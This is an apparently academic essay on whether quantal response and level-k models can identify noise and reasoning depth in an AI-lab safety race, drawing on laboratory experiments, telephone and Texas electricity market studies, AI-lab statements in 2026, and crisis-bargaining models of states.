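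At 10% risk, each lab would earn more by ignoring the recommendation, no matter how faithfully the other lab followed it. Even at 60% risk, a lab can exploit predictable advice if labs choose in every round, because a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a lab that always plays Safe.

Two labs that consult the same model could also receive opposite advice if they word their prompts differently, for example if one describes itself as bold. For Claude Opus 5, changing the executive in the prompt from very cautious to very risk-loving raised Unsafe play by 82 percentage points. This sensitivity is a reason for caution about simulated nuclear crises in which language models play national leaders.

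None of these experiments tested a person who can accept or reject a model's advice. The person might correct the model's mistakes about the state of the race, or might follow the advice only when it supports a decision they have already made. Either would change how often the lab plays Safe, and we can't tell which is more likely from measurements of the model alone.

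## Whether choices can reveal noise and depth of reasoning

For the volunteers in the AI race experiment, the fitted λ ranged from 0.011 to 0.083, depending on the risk they faced and on whether we treated them as choosing once or round by round. A larger sample would have narrowed the margin of error around each figure, but we still wouldn't have known which one to use. Statisticians call this a problem of identification. A parameter is identified if only one value would fit an unlimited amount of data. If several values would fit equally well, collecting more data of the same kind won't help us choose between them.

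### λ and the size of the payoffs

The logit formula multiplies λ by payoffs, so choices reveal only their product. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) points out that a careful player with little at stake and an erratic player with a lot at stake can behave identically. Its method estimates payoffs and noise together, but the researcher has to supply the overall size of the payoffs. If that size is ten times too large, the estimated λ is ten times too small, though the relative sizes of the payoffs are still correct.

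Suppose the volunteers at 60% risk cared about winning ten times as much as their pay suggests, so the prize was worth 1,000 points to them instead of 100. By a new calculation from the published payoffs, the same choices would then imply a λ of 0.0034 instead of 0.031. This would barely affect predictions for the same game, because the λ needed for a safe equilibrium would fall almost in proportion, from 0.306 to 0.031. In both cases, the volunteers' λ is about a tenth of what a safe equilibrium requires. Misjudging the prize's value matters when someone applies the original estimate of 0.031 to a different game.

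Researchers can at least make the units comparable. McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs of older experiments into 1982 US cents, according to the software tutorial *Doing statistical game theory*. Pechon-Elkins and Chun multiply λ by the average gap between a player's best and worst options, which gives a unitless number. Neither conversion helps if the payoff table leaves out what the players wanted.

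Mistakes about relative payoffs are worse. The instructions gave the maximum risk as 60%, but some volunteers may not have believed it. The volunteers' choices imply a λ of 0.014 if they acted as if the maximum were 50%, and 0.078 if they acted as if it were 65%. Above about 68%, no λ fits, because Safe would have been the better choice and they chose it less than half the time. These are also new calculations. To estimate λ for AI labs, outsiders would have to guess what risk each lab believes it faces.

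### Errors that can explain any behaviour

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) proves that, without the logit formula, quantal response equilibrium can exactly fit any pattern of play in which every action has some chance of being chosen. In any game with a finite number of actions, there are always errors, averaging zero, that make the pattern an equilibrium. This holds if the errors on different actions must be independent, and also if they can be related but must all have the same distribution.

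The second version is the more surprising, since it seems to rule out favouring one action. But suppose we want both players in the reference game to choose Safe 90% of the time at 10% risk, where Unsafe is then better by about 51 points. Let the error on Unsafe be equally likely to take any value from −300 to 300. Let the error on Safe be 60 points higher, except when that would take it past 300, in which case it is 540 points lower. Taken separately, the two errors have the same distribution and average zero. Yet nine times out of ten Safe gets 60 extra points, enough to overcome its disadvantage of 51. (This is a new calculation using their construction.)

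A good fit in a single game is therefore no evidence for QRE in general, however often people play the game. It is informative only to the extent that the researcher restricted the errors in advance. Nearly every application restricts them by assuming the logit formula, but Haile and colleagues warn that even this may rule out little in a symmetric game with two actions. In the reference game at 60% risk, the logit formula can fit any share of Safe play except those between 50% and 68% if λ is chosen to match.

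Goeree and colleagues replied with the conditions that define regular QRE, which exclude errors like the ones above. Haile and colleagues prefer to compare behaviour across several games, assuming that the distribution of errors stays the same. In a two-action game, the test is whether people choose Safe at least as often in the version where its expected advantage is larger.

The AI race experiment roughly passes this test. If the volunteers are treated as choosing between two fixed plans, Safe's advantage rises from −54 points at 10% risk to −8 at 60% and +20 at 90%. The share of Safe play at those risk levels was 36.0%, 44.2% and 43.6%, and the small drop between the last two is well within sampling error. But choices that barely change with risk can also pass this test, so the result isn't strong evidence that people were responding to payoffs.

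### One action, several levels

Level-k has a different identification problem, because players who reason to different depths may make the same choice. In a bargaining example from Zhang and Sarkar, two people divide ten items, and each gets what they claim only if the claims add up to ten or less. If a level-0 player claims seven, level 1 claims the remaining three, and level 2 claims seven again. An observer who sees a claim of seven can't tell whether the player has thought about the rival.

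In the Armstrong race, each level may choose a different amount of safety, but the choice also depends on the level-0 behavior from which the reasoning starts. A team that chooses a safety level of about 0.55 could be at level 2 if it started from a random level-0, at level 5 if it started from a fully safe rival, or at level 1 if it expects a rival at 0.58. The last two results are new calculations from the published payoffs. More observations of the same team would confirm the 0.55 but would not rule out any of these explanations.

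Noise and depth can also explain the same choices. At 10% risk, the volunteers chose Unsafe 64% of the time. A λ of 0.011 fits that share, but it would fit equally well if 72% of people chose at random and the other 28% worked out that Unsafe was better. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer derive the cognitive hierarchy as a special case of a noisy-response model in which players underestimate how precise the others are.

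The rule for errors can determine which level a player appears to have. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, explain that a level-1 player thinks the rival could do anything, so narrowly missing the best response reduces the expected payoff only slightly. A logit rule then treats a wide range of choices as plausible errors by a level-1 player. If everyone chose at random, level 1 would typically be the most frequent label, which may be one reason so many studies find that level to be the most common. In the paper's guessing games, only 14% of choices matched a level's prediction exactly, and the classification of the rest depended on the error rule.

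### The same person in another game

Georganas and colleagues also tested whether people keep the same level from one game to the next. Everyone played four "undercutting" games, presented as payoff tables, and six guessing games in which the best guess was a multiple of the other player's guess. Players saw no results between games. The table shows how often a person's estimated level was the same in two games.

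| Games compared | Same level | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

People's levels were fairly consistent across undercutting games but hardly consistent at all across guessing games. Knowing a person's level in one family of games did not help predict their level in the other, and knowing which of two people reasoned further in one family did not predict which would reason further in the other. Quizzes on strategic reasoning, memory and similar skills generally did not predict levels either.

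Georganas and colleagues conclude that level-k is one of several rules of thumb, and that only some games trigger it. When they changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that one guess was best whatever the rival did, few people chose it, which is hard to explain if the players were working out best responses.

The average number of reasoning steps across many people is more stable from game to game than any one person's number. Camerer and colleagues lost little accuracy by assuming the same average in different games. This would help predict the behaviour of a large population, but there are only a handful of leading AI labs, and predicting their behaviour depends on how far each one reasons.

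### λ when the stakes change

If λ is a fixed trait, people should make fewer costly mistakes when all payoffs rise together. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested this in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000), using games whose only Nash equilibrium requires both players to randomise. They found little support for it. A version of QRE in which people differ in precision fitted the data significantly better.

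Differences between people can make λ seem to change when nobody's precision has changed. Suppose half of a group chooses at random and the other half has a λ of 0.2. When two options differ by 10 points, 69% of the group picks the better one, which fits a common λ of 0.08. When they differ by 50 points, 75% do, which fits a common λ of 0.022. *Homogeneity Bias* warns about fitting one λ to people who probably have different error rates.

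Other attempts to use the same errors in several games have had mixed results. Haile and colleagues cite one experiment in which a single error distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs, and another in which a formal test rejected it. They also cite studies in which the best-fitting noise changed with the size of the payoffs or as players gained experience.

Experiments with larger prizes could show whether errors grow with the stakes, but they would cover only a tiny part of the range between the volunteers' £2 and the value of winning a real AI race.

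### How many choices it takes

Suppose none of these problems arises. The payoffs are known exactly, the logit formula is correct, and everyone has the same λ. We would still need many choices to estimate it. If x is the observed share of Safe play among n independent choices in the reference game, the estimate is ln(x/(1 − x)) divided by D(x), and its standard error is approximately

|1/(x(1 − x)) − λD′| / |D(x)| × √(x(1 − x)/n)

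where D′ is the amount by which Safe's advantage grows as the rival's Safe share goes from 0 to 1. At 60% risk, x was 0.442, D(x) is −7.59, D′ is 32.16 and λ is about 0.031. The standard error is then 0.201/√n, by a new calculation from the published payoffs.

| Independent choices | Standard error of λ | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0 to 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0 to 0.07 |
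| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.018 to 0.043 |

The first two ranges would extend below zero, but λ can't be negative. With 100 choices, we couldn't rule out that players ignore payoffs completely. A lab that faced one comparable decision a month would take more than eight years to make that many choices.

Some questions need much less data. At any λ above 0.306, players should settle at about 90% Safe or more, or at almost no Safe play. Four Safe choices out of ten would be very unlikely in either case, so even a sample that small could show that players aren't precise enough for a safe equilibrium. The standard error also depends on the game. At 10% risk, where the payoff gap is much larger, it would be only 0.004 with 100 choices.

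Real choices are rarely independent. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices made after the first round by 172 pairs of players, who were reacting to each other. If choices within a pair had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the full set would provide about as much information as 500 independent choices. The loss of information could be greater for labs that copy each other's safety policies or hire each other's staff.

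### Private reasons that look like errors

A lab that never makes a mistake can look completely random to an outsider. Imagine that each lab in the reference game tests its own system and learns that its setback risk is either 30% or 90%, with equal chances. Outsiders know only that the average is 60%. If its rival plays Safe half the time, a lab gets 32.2 from Safe. Unsafe is worth 66.4 to a lab with the low risk and 9.5 to one with the high risk, so the first always plays Unsafe and the second always plays Safe. Each lab therefore plays Safe half the time, which confirms the other's expectation. An outsider who used the average risk would estimate λ at exactly zero. (This is a made-up case with payoffs from the reference game.)

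Concern for the other player can distort λ in a similar way. If each volunteer at 10% risk valued the other's earnings half as much as their own, they would lose much less by playing Safe, because most of what a Safe player gives up goes to the rival. The same 36% share of Safe play would then imply a λ of 0.020 rather than 0.011, so ignoring this concern would make people look almost twice as noisy as they are.

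Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, list concern for others and mistaken beliefs among the reasons QRE may fail to fit an experiment. Their own subjects also chose the option at the top of the screen too often. This shared bias isn't noise, because it pushes everybody in the same direction.

If we add a constant bias toward Unsafe to the two-plan version of the AI race, some λ can fit the 90% risk treatment. With a λ of 0.0043 and a bias worth 79 points, the model matches the choices at 10% and 90% risk exactly, and predicts 59% Unsafe at 60% risk, where the observed figure was 56%. But a bias worth most of the prize is hard to believe, and fitting λ to single rounds also made the 90% treatment fit, without needing a bias.

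Repeating a decision can sometimes distinguish errors from private reasons. If a player faces the same decision again and has learned nothing new, a private reason should lead to the same choice, but a new error may not. Haile and colleagues suggest another check. The standard model that explains variation by private information assumes this information is independent between players, so if two players' choices in the same game are correlated, that version of the model is wrong.

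### Experiments that would help

Hoelzemann and colleagues show that researchers don't have to assume the logit formula if they can change payoffs. The experimenter keeps the first player's payoffs fixed and varies the second player's, which changes how often the second player chooses Safe. The first player's expected advantage from Safe changes linearly with that frequency. Plotting how often the first player chooses Safe against this advantage shows the pattern of errors. The experimenter then repeats this with different payoffs for the first player. If QRE is right and the errors haven't changed, both versions should give the same pattern.

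An experiment with a matching game strongly rejected the logit formula. People made more small and very large errors than the formula predicts, and fewer medium-sized ones. The test rejected QRE for 70% of participants under the usual assumptions, including logit errors, but for only 30% when the errors and the value of money could take any reasonable form. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) similarly rejects QRE for its subjects as a group, but does not reject it for over half of them individually. Many earlier rejections of QRE may have been rejections of the logit formula or of the assumption that everyone is alike.

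An AI race experiment of this kind would have to use a risk level at which Safe's advantage over Unsafe depends strongly on the rival's behaviour. At 10% risk, changing the rival's behaviour from always Unsafe to always Safe moves that advantage only from −55.8 to −50.4, too little to reveal much about errors. At 60% risk, the same change moves it from −21.8 to +10.4, a range that includes choices where Unsafe is clearly better, choices where the two are nearly equal and some where Safe is better.

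Asking players what they expect would separate noise from wrong beliefs. At 60% risk, choosing Unsafe is right for a player who gives the rival a 50% chance of playing Safe, but a player who puts that chance at 90% gives up about 7 points by choosing it. But questions and instructions can change how people think. In an earlier study of the same kind of guessing game, 49% of choices matched a level exactly, compared with 14% in the study by Georganas and colleagues, who suspect that the earlier study's longer instructions, and a test that made people calculate best responses, caused much of the difference.

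Researchers can measure depth of reasoning with games in which each level has its own action. Zhang and Sarkar's ring game seats five players in a circle. Each player asks for up to 20 points and receives them. Asking for exactly 3 fewer than the neighbour on one side earns a 10-point bonus, and asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the other side earns a 3-point bonus. If level-0 players ask for 20, players at levels 1 to 9 ask for 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, respectively. Because the numbers go up as well as down, a player can't reach a deep level just by repeatedly subtracting 3. Level-10 players ask for 20 again, so their choices look the same as those of level-0 players.

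Researchers who study labs in the field can't set the payoffs, so they have to wait for circumstances to change. In repeated games, the number of different rival policies they must observe depends on how many separate features the payoffs have, according to *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (2026). Even then, they could work out from one lab's payoffs how it should respond to a given rival, but not which equilibrium the labs would reach together.

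### What holds across a range of λ

Researchers who can't find a single value can still work out which values fit the data. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) does this for payoffs, recovering every payoff table consistent with the observed play. Virk and colleagues do something similar when their data can't determine payoffs and noise uniquely. For an AI race, we can choose a wide range for λ and see which predictions hold across all of it.

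The next table does this for the reference game, with λ anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1. The figures are new calculations from the published payoffs.

| Setback risk p | Safe share at λ = 0.01 | Safe share at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 48% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 99% |

A tenfold uncertainty about λ makes it nearly impossible to say how many players will choose Safe. But it doesn't affect which action most of them choose, or the prediction that higher risk leads to more Safe play. There is also no mostly safe equilibrium at 60% risk, because the whole range of λ lies below 0.306. If λ could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1, such an equilibrium could exist.

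In a level-k model, knowing the range of depths at which teams might reason can narrow the estimate of risk even when level-0 behavior is unknown. In the Armstrong race, if both teams reason in the same way and at least three steps ahead, the chance of disaster is between 38% and 52%, whatever level-0 is. If they might reason only one step ahead, the range widens to between 18% and 67%.

A regulator can sometimes choose a policy that works throughout the range. At 10% risk, if the expected fine exceeds the 53.1 points that make Safe risk-dominant, most players on the principal branch choose Safe at every positive λ, as does every level-k player who starts from a random level-0. With a fine of 70 points, the Safe share would be 54% at a λ of 0.01 and 87% at 0.1. The regulator could therefore set the fine without knowing λ, but would need to know λ to predict how much unsafe development would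 remain.

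## Evidence about firms and AI labs

Economists have estimated how far companies think ahead about their rivals in at least two industries, local telephone service and electricity. Many managers in both seem to have reasoned only a step or two ahead, even with millions of dollars at stake.

### Entry into local telephone markets

A 1996 law opened American local telephone service to competition, and new firms had to choose which cities to enter without knowing where the others would go. In *Who thinks about the competition?* (2010 manuscript, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011), Goldfarb and Xiao fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to the choices that 96 firms made in 234 medium-sized cities in 1998. On average, 25 firms were licensed to serve each city, and two of them operated there.

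In the model, a level-0 firm enters any city that would be profitable without competitors. A level-1 firm expects level-0 rivals to crowd into the attractive cities, so it usually stays out of them. Firms at higher levels expect a mix of rival types, and their choices fall in between. If most firms are at level 0 or level 1, their choices about the same city should differ widely, and this spread helps to show how far firms reason.

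Firms reasoned an estimated 2.6 steps on average, compared with about 1.5 for players in many laboratory games. About 7% of firms ignored their rivals and 19% took one step. Having five years of industry experience instead of one raised a manager's expected number of steps by 26%. A degree in economics or business had a similar effect, mainly for managers with little experience. Firms estimated to be more strategic were more likely to survive until 2002.

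By then many firms had failed, and the average had risen to 4.35. The survivors may have learned, or the less strategic firms may have gone out of business. The later figure is also less reliable because firms could now see where their rivals operated, whereas the model assumes they all choose at once.

Goldfarb and Xiao had no data on profits, and they acknowledge other possible explanations. For example, experienced managers might have had better inside information about rivals' plans, which would also have kept them out of crowded cities.

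### Bidding for electricity in Texas

Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) had better data in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*. Texas power companies sell most of their electricity in advance, and an hourly auction covers the gap between planned and actual demand. Each company bids by offering different amounts at different prices. The researchers knew every bid and could work out production costs from fuel prices and the efficiency of each power station, so they could compare each company's bids with the bids that would have earned it the most profit.

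Only one company, Reliant, earned more than half of the profit it could have gained from the auction. The others would have done better by looking up their rivals' combined bids from three days earlier, which the grid operator had published, and bidding as if they would be the same today. Ideal bidding would have earned each company between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than staying out of the auction.

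Hortaçsu and colleagues explain these losses with a cognitive hierarchy. A level-0 company uses the auction only to meet its existing contracts, whatever the price. A level-1 company thinks all its rivals do this, so it overestimates its power to raise the price by holding electricity back. Companies at higher levels expect more competition and offer more electricity at lower prices.

The researchers fitted this model to 12 companies in 99 auctions. Size was the best predictor of a company's level. The smallest company had about a 50% chance of being level 0 and a 35% chance of being level 1. Only the largest companies bid roughly as Nash equilibrium predicts.

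A two-month shutdown at a nuclear plant provided a test that depends less on the details of the model. With less cheap power available, each company had more to gain by holding out for a higher price. The three largest companies changed their bids accordingly, while the three smallest responded to changes in their own costs but not to this change in the market.

Larger companies seem to have done better because of the people they employed. When the model accounted for whether a company's trading staff had a degree in economics, business or finance, the estimated effect of size fell by almost 80%. In interviews, the researchers found that large companies had trading floors, employees with PhDs and their own software, while small ones had a few people with little time for the auction. Practice seems to have helped very little. The companies had already been bidding every hour for a year when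 the study began, and their estimated levels of reasoning hardly changed over the next six months.

Hortaçsu and colleagues did not fit a quantal response equilibrium. They argue that it wouldn't suit companies that kept choosing unprofitable bids, since noisy best responses should favour profitable ones. A weakness of their own model is that they chose its level-0 behaviour partly to resemble the bids of the least successful companies. Pakes (2017), discussing an early draft, noted that the study needed detailed, untested assumptions, but added that research had to start somewhere.

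### Why labs are harder to study

Both studies used many decisions made under similar rules. Goldfarb and Xiao had 5,906 combinations of firm and city, so they could observe the same firm facing different sets of rivals. The Texas researchers also knew the power stations' costs. Without that information, they couldn't have told whether a high bid reflected high costs or a wrong guess about rivals. The leading AI labs, however, are all in one race, and outsiders don't know what each lab expects to gain from speed or how much danger it expects.

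Labs are large and can hire the kind of people whose firms did best in both industries, which is some reason to expect deeper reasoning from them than from a small power company. But in Texas it mattered whether the company had put such people in charge of the decision, and a lab with excellent researchers may have nobody whose job is to predict what other labs will do.

Deeper reasoning might also have different effects in AI than in Texas. In Texas it would have helped the public by getting cheap power stations to run more often. Raising the least strategic companies to the middle level would have made the market 9% to 16% more efficient, according to the model. In the Armstrong race, further steps of reasoning make a disaster more likely if labs start by expecting a careful rival.

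### What labs do and say

Release dates are easy to collect. A lab that regularly brings its releases forward after a rival's launch is paying attention to that rival, so it is probably not at level 0. Beyond that, release dates are little help in estimating a lab's depth of reasoning. Two labs may release models in the same month because both received new chips, and a release date doesn't show how long the lab had been using the model internally.

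Safety policies could be more informative. Suppose that under a lab's policy, it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without them. This clause is evidence about the lab's payoffs, because it shows that the lab considers being the only careful one too great a disadvantage. The clause may also be a threat meant to keep rivals careful, and we would learn whether the lab means it only if a rival triggered it.

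In January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei spoke in favour of a pause that every competitor joined, but their remarks are compatible with several games. In both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, players would rather all hold back than all race, but only in the stag hunt does each prefer to hold back when the other does. Wanting everyone to pause is therefore weak evidence that a lab would pause if everyone else did. Amodei's comment that an enforceable agreement would be hard to get suggests that he doubted rivals would keep their word, which concerns his beliefs rather than his payoffs.

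A lab might say the same thing about a pause whatever it intended to do. At 60% risk in the reference game, a player who plays Safe gains 53.6 points if the rival also plays Safe, and a player who races gains 21.4 points if the rival plays Safe. Either player would therefore like to persuade the rival to be careful, and can talk about a pause without losing anything.

Labs also speak to governments and the public. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes how Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow the development of frontier AI, and how Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. It also cites critics who warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition. A chief executive might sincerely fear a disaster and also benefit from such protection, so we can't tell from the statement alone which motive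 matters more. The telephone companies' announcements give reason for caution, because Goldfarb and Xiao found little correlation between the cities that firms said they would enter and those they did. They suggest that some announcements may have been meant to please regulators.

Continuing to race doesn't prove that a lab is confused or insincere either. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms that make no mistakes and understand their rivals perfectly divide their resources between speed and safety. If there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

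### A delay and a proposal on the same day

On November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is better evidence than a remark at a conference because a lab can lose something by delaying, though how much the delay reveals depends on the size of the loss. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

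A race model by the economist Li Gan gives a rough idea of how much a delay would hurt a lab commercially. Suppose three labs are level and one finishes six weeks late. By a new calculation from Gan's formula, its chance of winning the main prize falls from 33.3% to 31.1%. If it finishes three days late, its chance falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. A lab could accept a drop that small for many reasons, including the benefit to its reputation.

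We can't infer much about depth of reasoning or noise from Anthropic's delay. Anthropic may have expected rivals to follow, or it may have thought the work was worth doing whatever they did. Amodei explained the decision publicly, so it is very unlikely to have been a mistake, but the noise in quantal response can also represent private reasons that outsiders left out of the payoffs.

When one lab delays, its rivals' reactions may not show whether they thought about the delay, since labs that ignored it and labs that considered it carefully could both carry on as before. In Gan's main example, the best response to a slightly slower rival is to keep going at the same speed, because two effects on the incentive to hurry cancel out.

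Also on November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal suggests that OpenAI sees some value in joint restraint, but it committed OpenAI to nothing if the others refused. OpenAI suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on this measure but argued that it was easy to game. A lab can support limits in general and still prefer a measure that slows its rivals more than itself, so detailed negotiations would reveal more about payoffs than the first proposal does.

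If the two announcements had a common cause, such as political pressure or earlier talks between the companies, they shouldn't count as separate observations.

### A race fitted to Nash equilibrium

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race by assuming that the labs are in Nash equilibrium. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A larger share helps a lab finish sooner but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one lab ruins them all. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize against a rival by e^κ. Like λ, this contest sensitivity κ appears in a logit formula, but it describes how the market awards the prize, not how the labs choose.

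Nobody has measured κ, so Gan works backwards. He assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on research and looks for the κ that would make this a Nash equilibrium. The condition is

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here V is how much one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard, N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. At 50% research, V is about 8.3% a month. With three labs and a discount rate of 0.25%, the first term on the right is 0.75%. The contest has to account for the remaining 7.5%, which gives κ = 0.075 when π = 0.5. A lab with a one-year head start then has 2.5 times its rival's odds.

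κ is whatever remains after the other terms, so it includes the effect of anything else that makes labs race. The next table shows the κ that would produce the same 50% share under other assumptions. All figures except those in the first row are new calculations from Gan's published formulas and results.

| Assumption about the labs | κ needed for 50% research |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 0.075 |
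| Nash equilibrium, but labs believe the chance is 25% | 0.010 |
| Each lab expects its rivals to race at the maximum speed | 0.076 |
| Each lab expects its rivals to finish a year after it | 0.106 |
| Each lab expects its rivals to finish about four years after it | none |

The last three rows treat the labs as level-1 players with different assumptions about level-0 play. A lab that expects slow rivals is already likely to win, so speed has to matter more to keep it at 50%. If it expects to finish about four years ahead, no value of κ is enough. A researcher who wrongly assumed Nash equilibrium would report 0.075 in every case.

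Noise can be even harder to detect. In this model a lab can spend between 0 and 95% of its computing power on research. Labs that picked a share completely at random would average 47.5%, whatever κ was. Fitting a Nash equilibrium to that average would give a κ of about 0.074, almost the same as Gan's.

The mistake would matter for policy. In Gan's model, if speed no longer affected who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If labs were choosing at random, the same reform would change nothing. If they were racing because they believed the 25% figure when 75% was right, correcting that belief would cut their research share to between 0.3% and 3%, with no change to the prize.

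Gan calibrates κ to a 50% share taken from a scenario and doesn't present it as a measurement. Even if that share were correct, it would determine only the product of κ and π, so a prize half as important with a κ twice as large would fit equally well. The calibration shows how strong the contest would have to be if labs were perfect strategists, and we need other evidence to know whether they are.

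### Is a lab a single decision-maker?

All these models treat a lab as one player with one set of beliefs. This was reasonable for the Texas auctions, because a small trading team made the same kind of decision every day. The estimated level describes that team's bidding, and the same company's engineers or lawyers might have reasoned differently. Goldfarb and Xiao could not separate firms from their chief executives, and they point out that owners choose whom to hire.

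A company's internal incentives can also make its managers' reasoning look shallow. Telephone firms that belonged to larger communications companies had lower estimated reasoning levels, although their managers had more experience than managers at other firms. Goldfarb and Xiao suspect that the parent companies rewarded these managers for growth and covered their losses. If so, the managers may have understood the competition but not minded a crowded market.

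In an AI lab, the chief executive, the board, investors and senior staff can influence a major release. Suppose three people each judge correctly whether to release a model 70% of the time, independently of each other. If the majority decides, the lab makes the right choice 78% of the time, and its fitted λ is about 1.5 times that of each person. If all three must agree before a release, the lab releases only 34% of the time when releasing is better. An outsider would conclude that the lab preferred the worse option, and no positive λ would fit these choices.

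Disagreement can look like noise even when nobody makes mistakes. Suppose the board prefers racing to slowing down and slowing down to pausing. Investors prefer slowing down, then pausing, then racing, and staff prefer pausing, then racing, then slowing down. If any two groups can outvote the third, racing beats slowing down, slowing down beats pausing, and pausing beats racing. The result depends on which two options they compare first, so the lab could reverse its policy without anyone changing their mind. (Both examples are made up.)

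We can still treat a lab as one player if the same people decide in the same way each time. The estimate then describes the lab's decision procedure and may stop applying when the board changes or a chief executive leaves.

### What researchers could estimate now

The closest match to the telephone study would be a study of the labs' entry into product markets such as coding assistants or video generation. There are enough products to compare, and outsiders can see who entered and when. Prices are also public, but to repeat the Texas study, researchers would need to know each lab's cost of running its models. Either study could show how far labs think ahead in ordinary business. The results might not apply to safety decisions, since people's estimated levels often change from one kind of game to another.

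Researchers could also look for an equivalent of the nuclear shutdown, such as a chip shortage that affects only one lab. If the other labs changed their pace in response, they would at least be taking that rival into account.

For decisions about safety, public data are not enough to estimate λ or a level. Labs would have to release records such as these:

- each decision to train, delay or release a major model, with its date and the options that the lab rejected
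- the probabilities that the decision-makers gave at the time to what their rivals would do
- their estimates of the danger and of what a delay would cost
- the division of computing power between research, safety and customers
- who could approve or veto the decision

The Texas researchers obtained their data through a one-time arrangement with the state's utility regulator. Something similar might work for AI. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, committed to external audits and to board committees that oversee the results. As Gan notes, the accord doesn't require the companies to publish the findings, but auditors could collect these records and give researchers access later.

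If the auditor sealed each forecast on the day of the decision and opened it a few years later, the delay would reduce two problems. A lab that expected rivals to read its forecasts immediately might write them to influence those rivals, and competition authorities might object to labs exchanging their plans.

Even a short record of labs' forecasts about their rivals could test whether labs have correct beliefs about each other, as both Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium assume. Suppose a lab had said 20 times that a rival was 90% likely to release a model within three months, and the rival had done so only 10 times. If the forecasts were accurate and the 20 cases independent, the chance of 10 or fewer releases would be less than 1 in 100,000.

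## Evidence about states

Governments have left a much longer record of conflict than AI labs, and political scientists have used quantal response to study it since the 1990s. In *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, Signorino (1999) objected to explaining wars with ordinary regressions, which treat each state's choice as if nobody would respond to it, and built statistical models in which each state anticipates an uncertain reply. Signorino used one of these to reanalyse Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman's well-known game-theoretic model of war and found at best modest support for it.

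### A crisis in two steps

*A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) uses the same game as its theory and its statistical model. In the game, one state threatens the ally of another, the defender, and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, the defender decides whether to fight or give in.

Each state's payoff from each outcome has a part that everyone can see and a private part that only that state knows. The private parts average zero and have a standard deviation of σ. Let d be the visible part of what the defender gains by fighting instead of giving in. As far as the attacker can tell, the chance that the defender will fight is

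Φ(d / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when d is zero and approaches 100% as d grows. The attacker uses this chance to work out what an attack is worth on average, compares that with leaving the ally alone, and chooses by a similar rule.

The next table shows a new calculation from the published formulas. It assumes that σ is 1 and that the attacker's visible payoff is 2 if the defender gives in, −2 if there is a war, and 0 if there is no attack.

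| Defender's gain from fighting, d | Chance the defender would fight | Chance of an attack | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8% | 89% | 7% |
| −1 | 24% | 79% | 19% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 76% | 21% | 16% |
| 2 | 92% | 11% | 10% |

War is most likely in the middle, where the attacker is least sure of the reply. With equal numbers of crises from each row, a regression that assumed a steady effect of d on war would find almost no effect, even though d influences both states' decisions. Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) report that in Signorino's simulations, ordinary regressions sometimes led to the opposite of the correct conclusion.

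Researchers don't know the payoffs in real crises, so they assume that the visible parts of the payoffs depend on things they can measure, such as the balance of forces. They then look for the weights that make the observed choices most likely. As with λ, they can't separate the noise from the size of the payoffs using choices alone. They usually fix σ, often at 1, and estimate the payoffs in units of noise, so these studies don't measure how noisy states' choices are.

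The noise in a quantal response model may come from sources other than decision-makers' mistakes. Signorino (2003) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty in such models: errors by decision-makers, private information, and errors in the researcher's variables. Better archives could reduce the third, which could make the same government look less erratic.

### What the crisis data showed

Signorino and Tarar applied their model to 58 crises that the political scientist Paul Huth had collected. They found that nuclear weapons, military alliances, arms transfers, trade and the long-term balance of forces all affected whether deterrence succeeded, which contradicted many of Huth's findings. Democratic defenders were more likely to fight for their allies. The model correctly predicted over 96% of the attackers' choices and over 93% of the outcomes.

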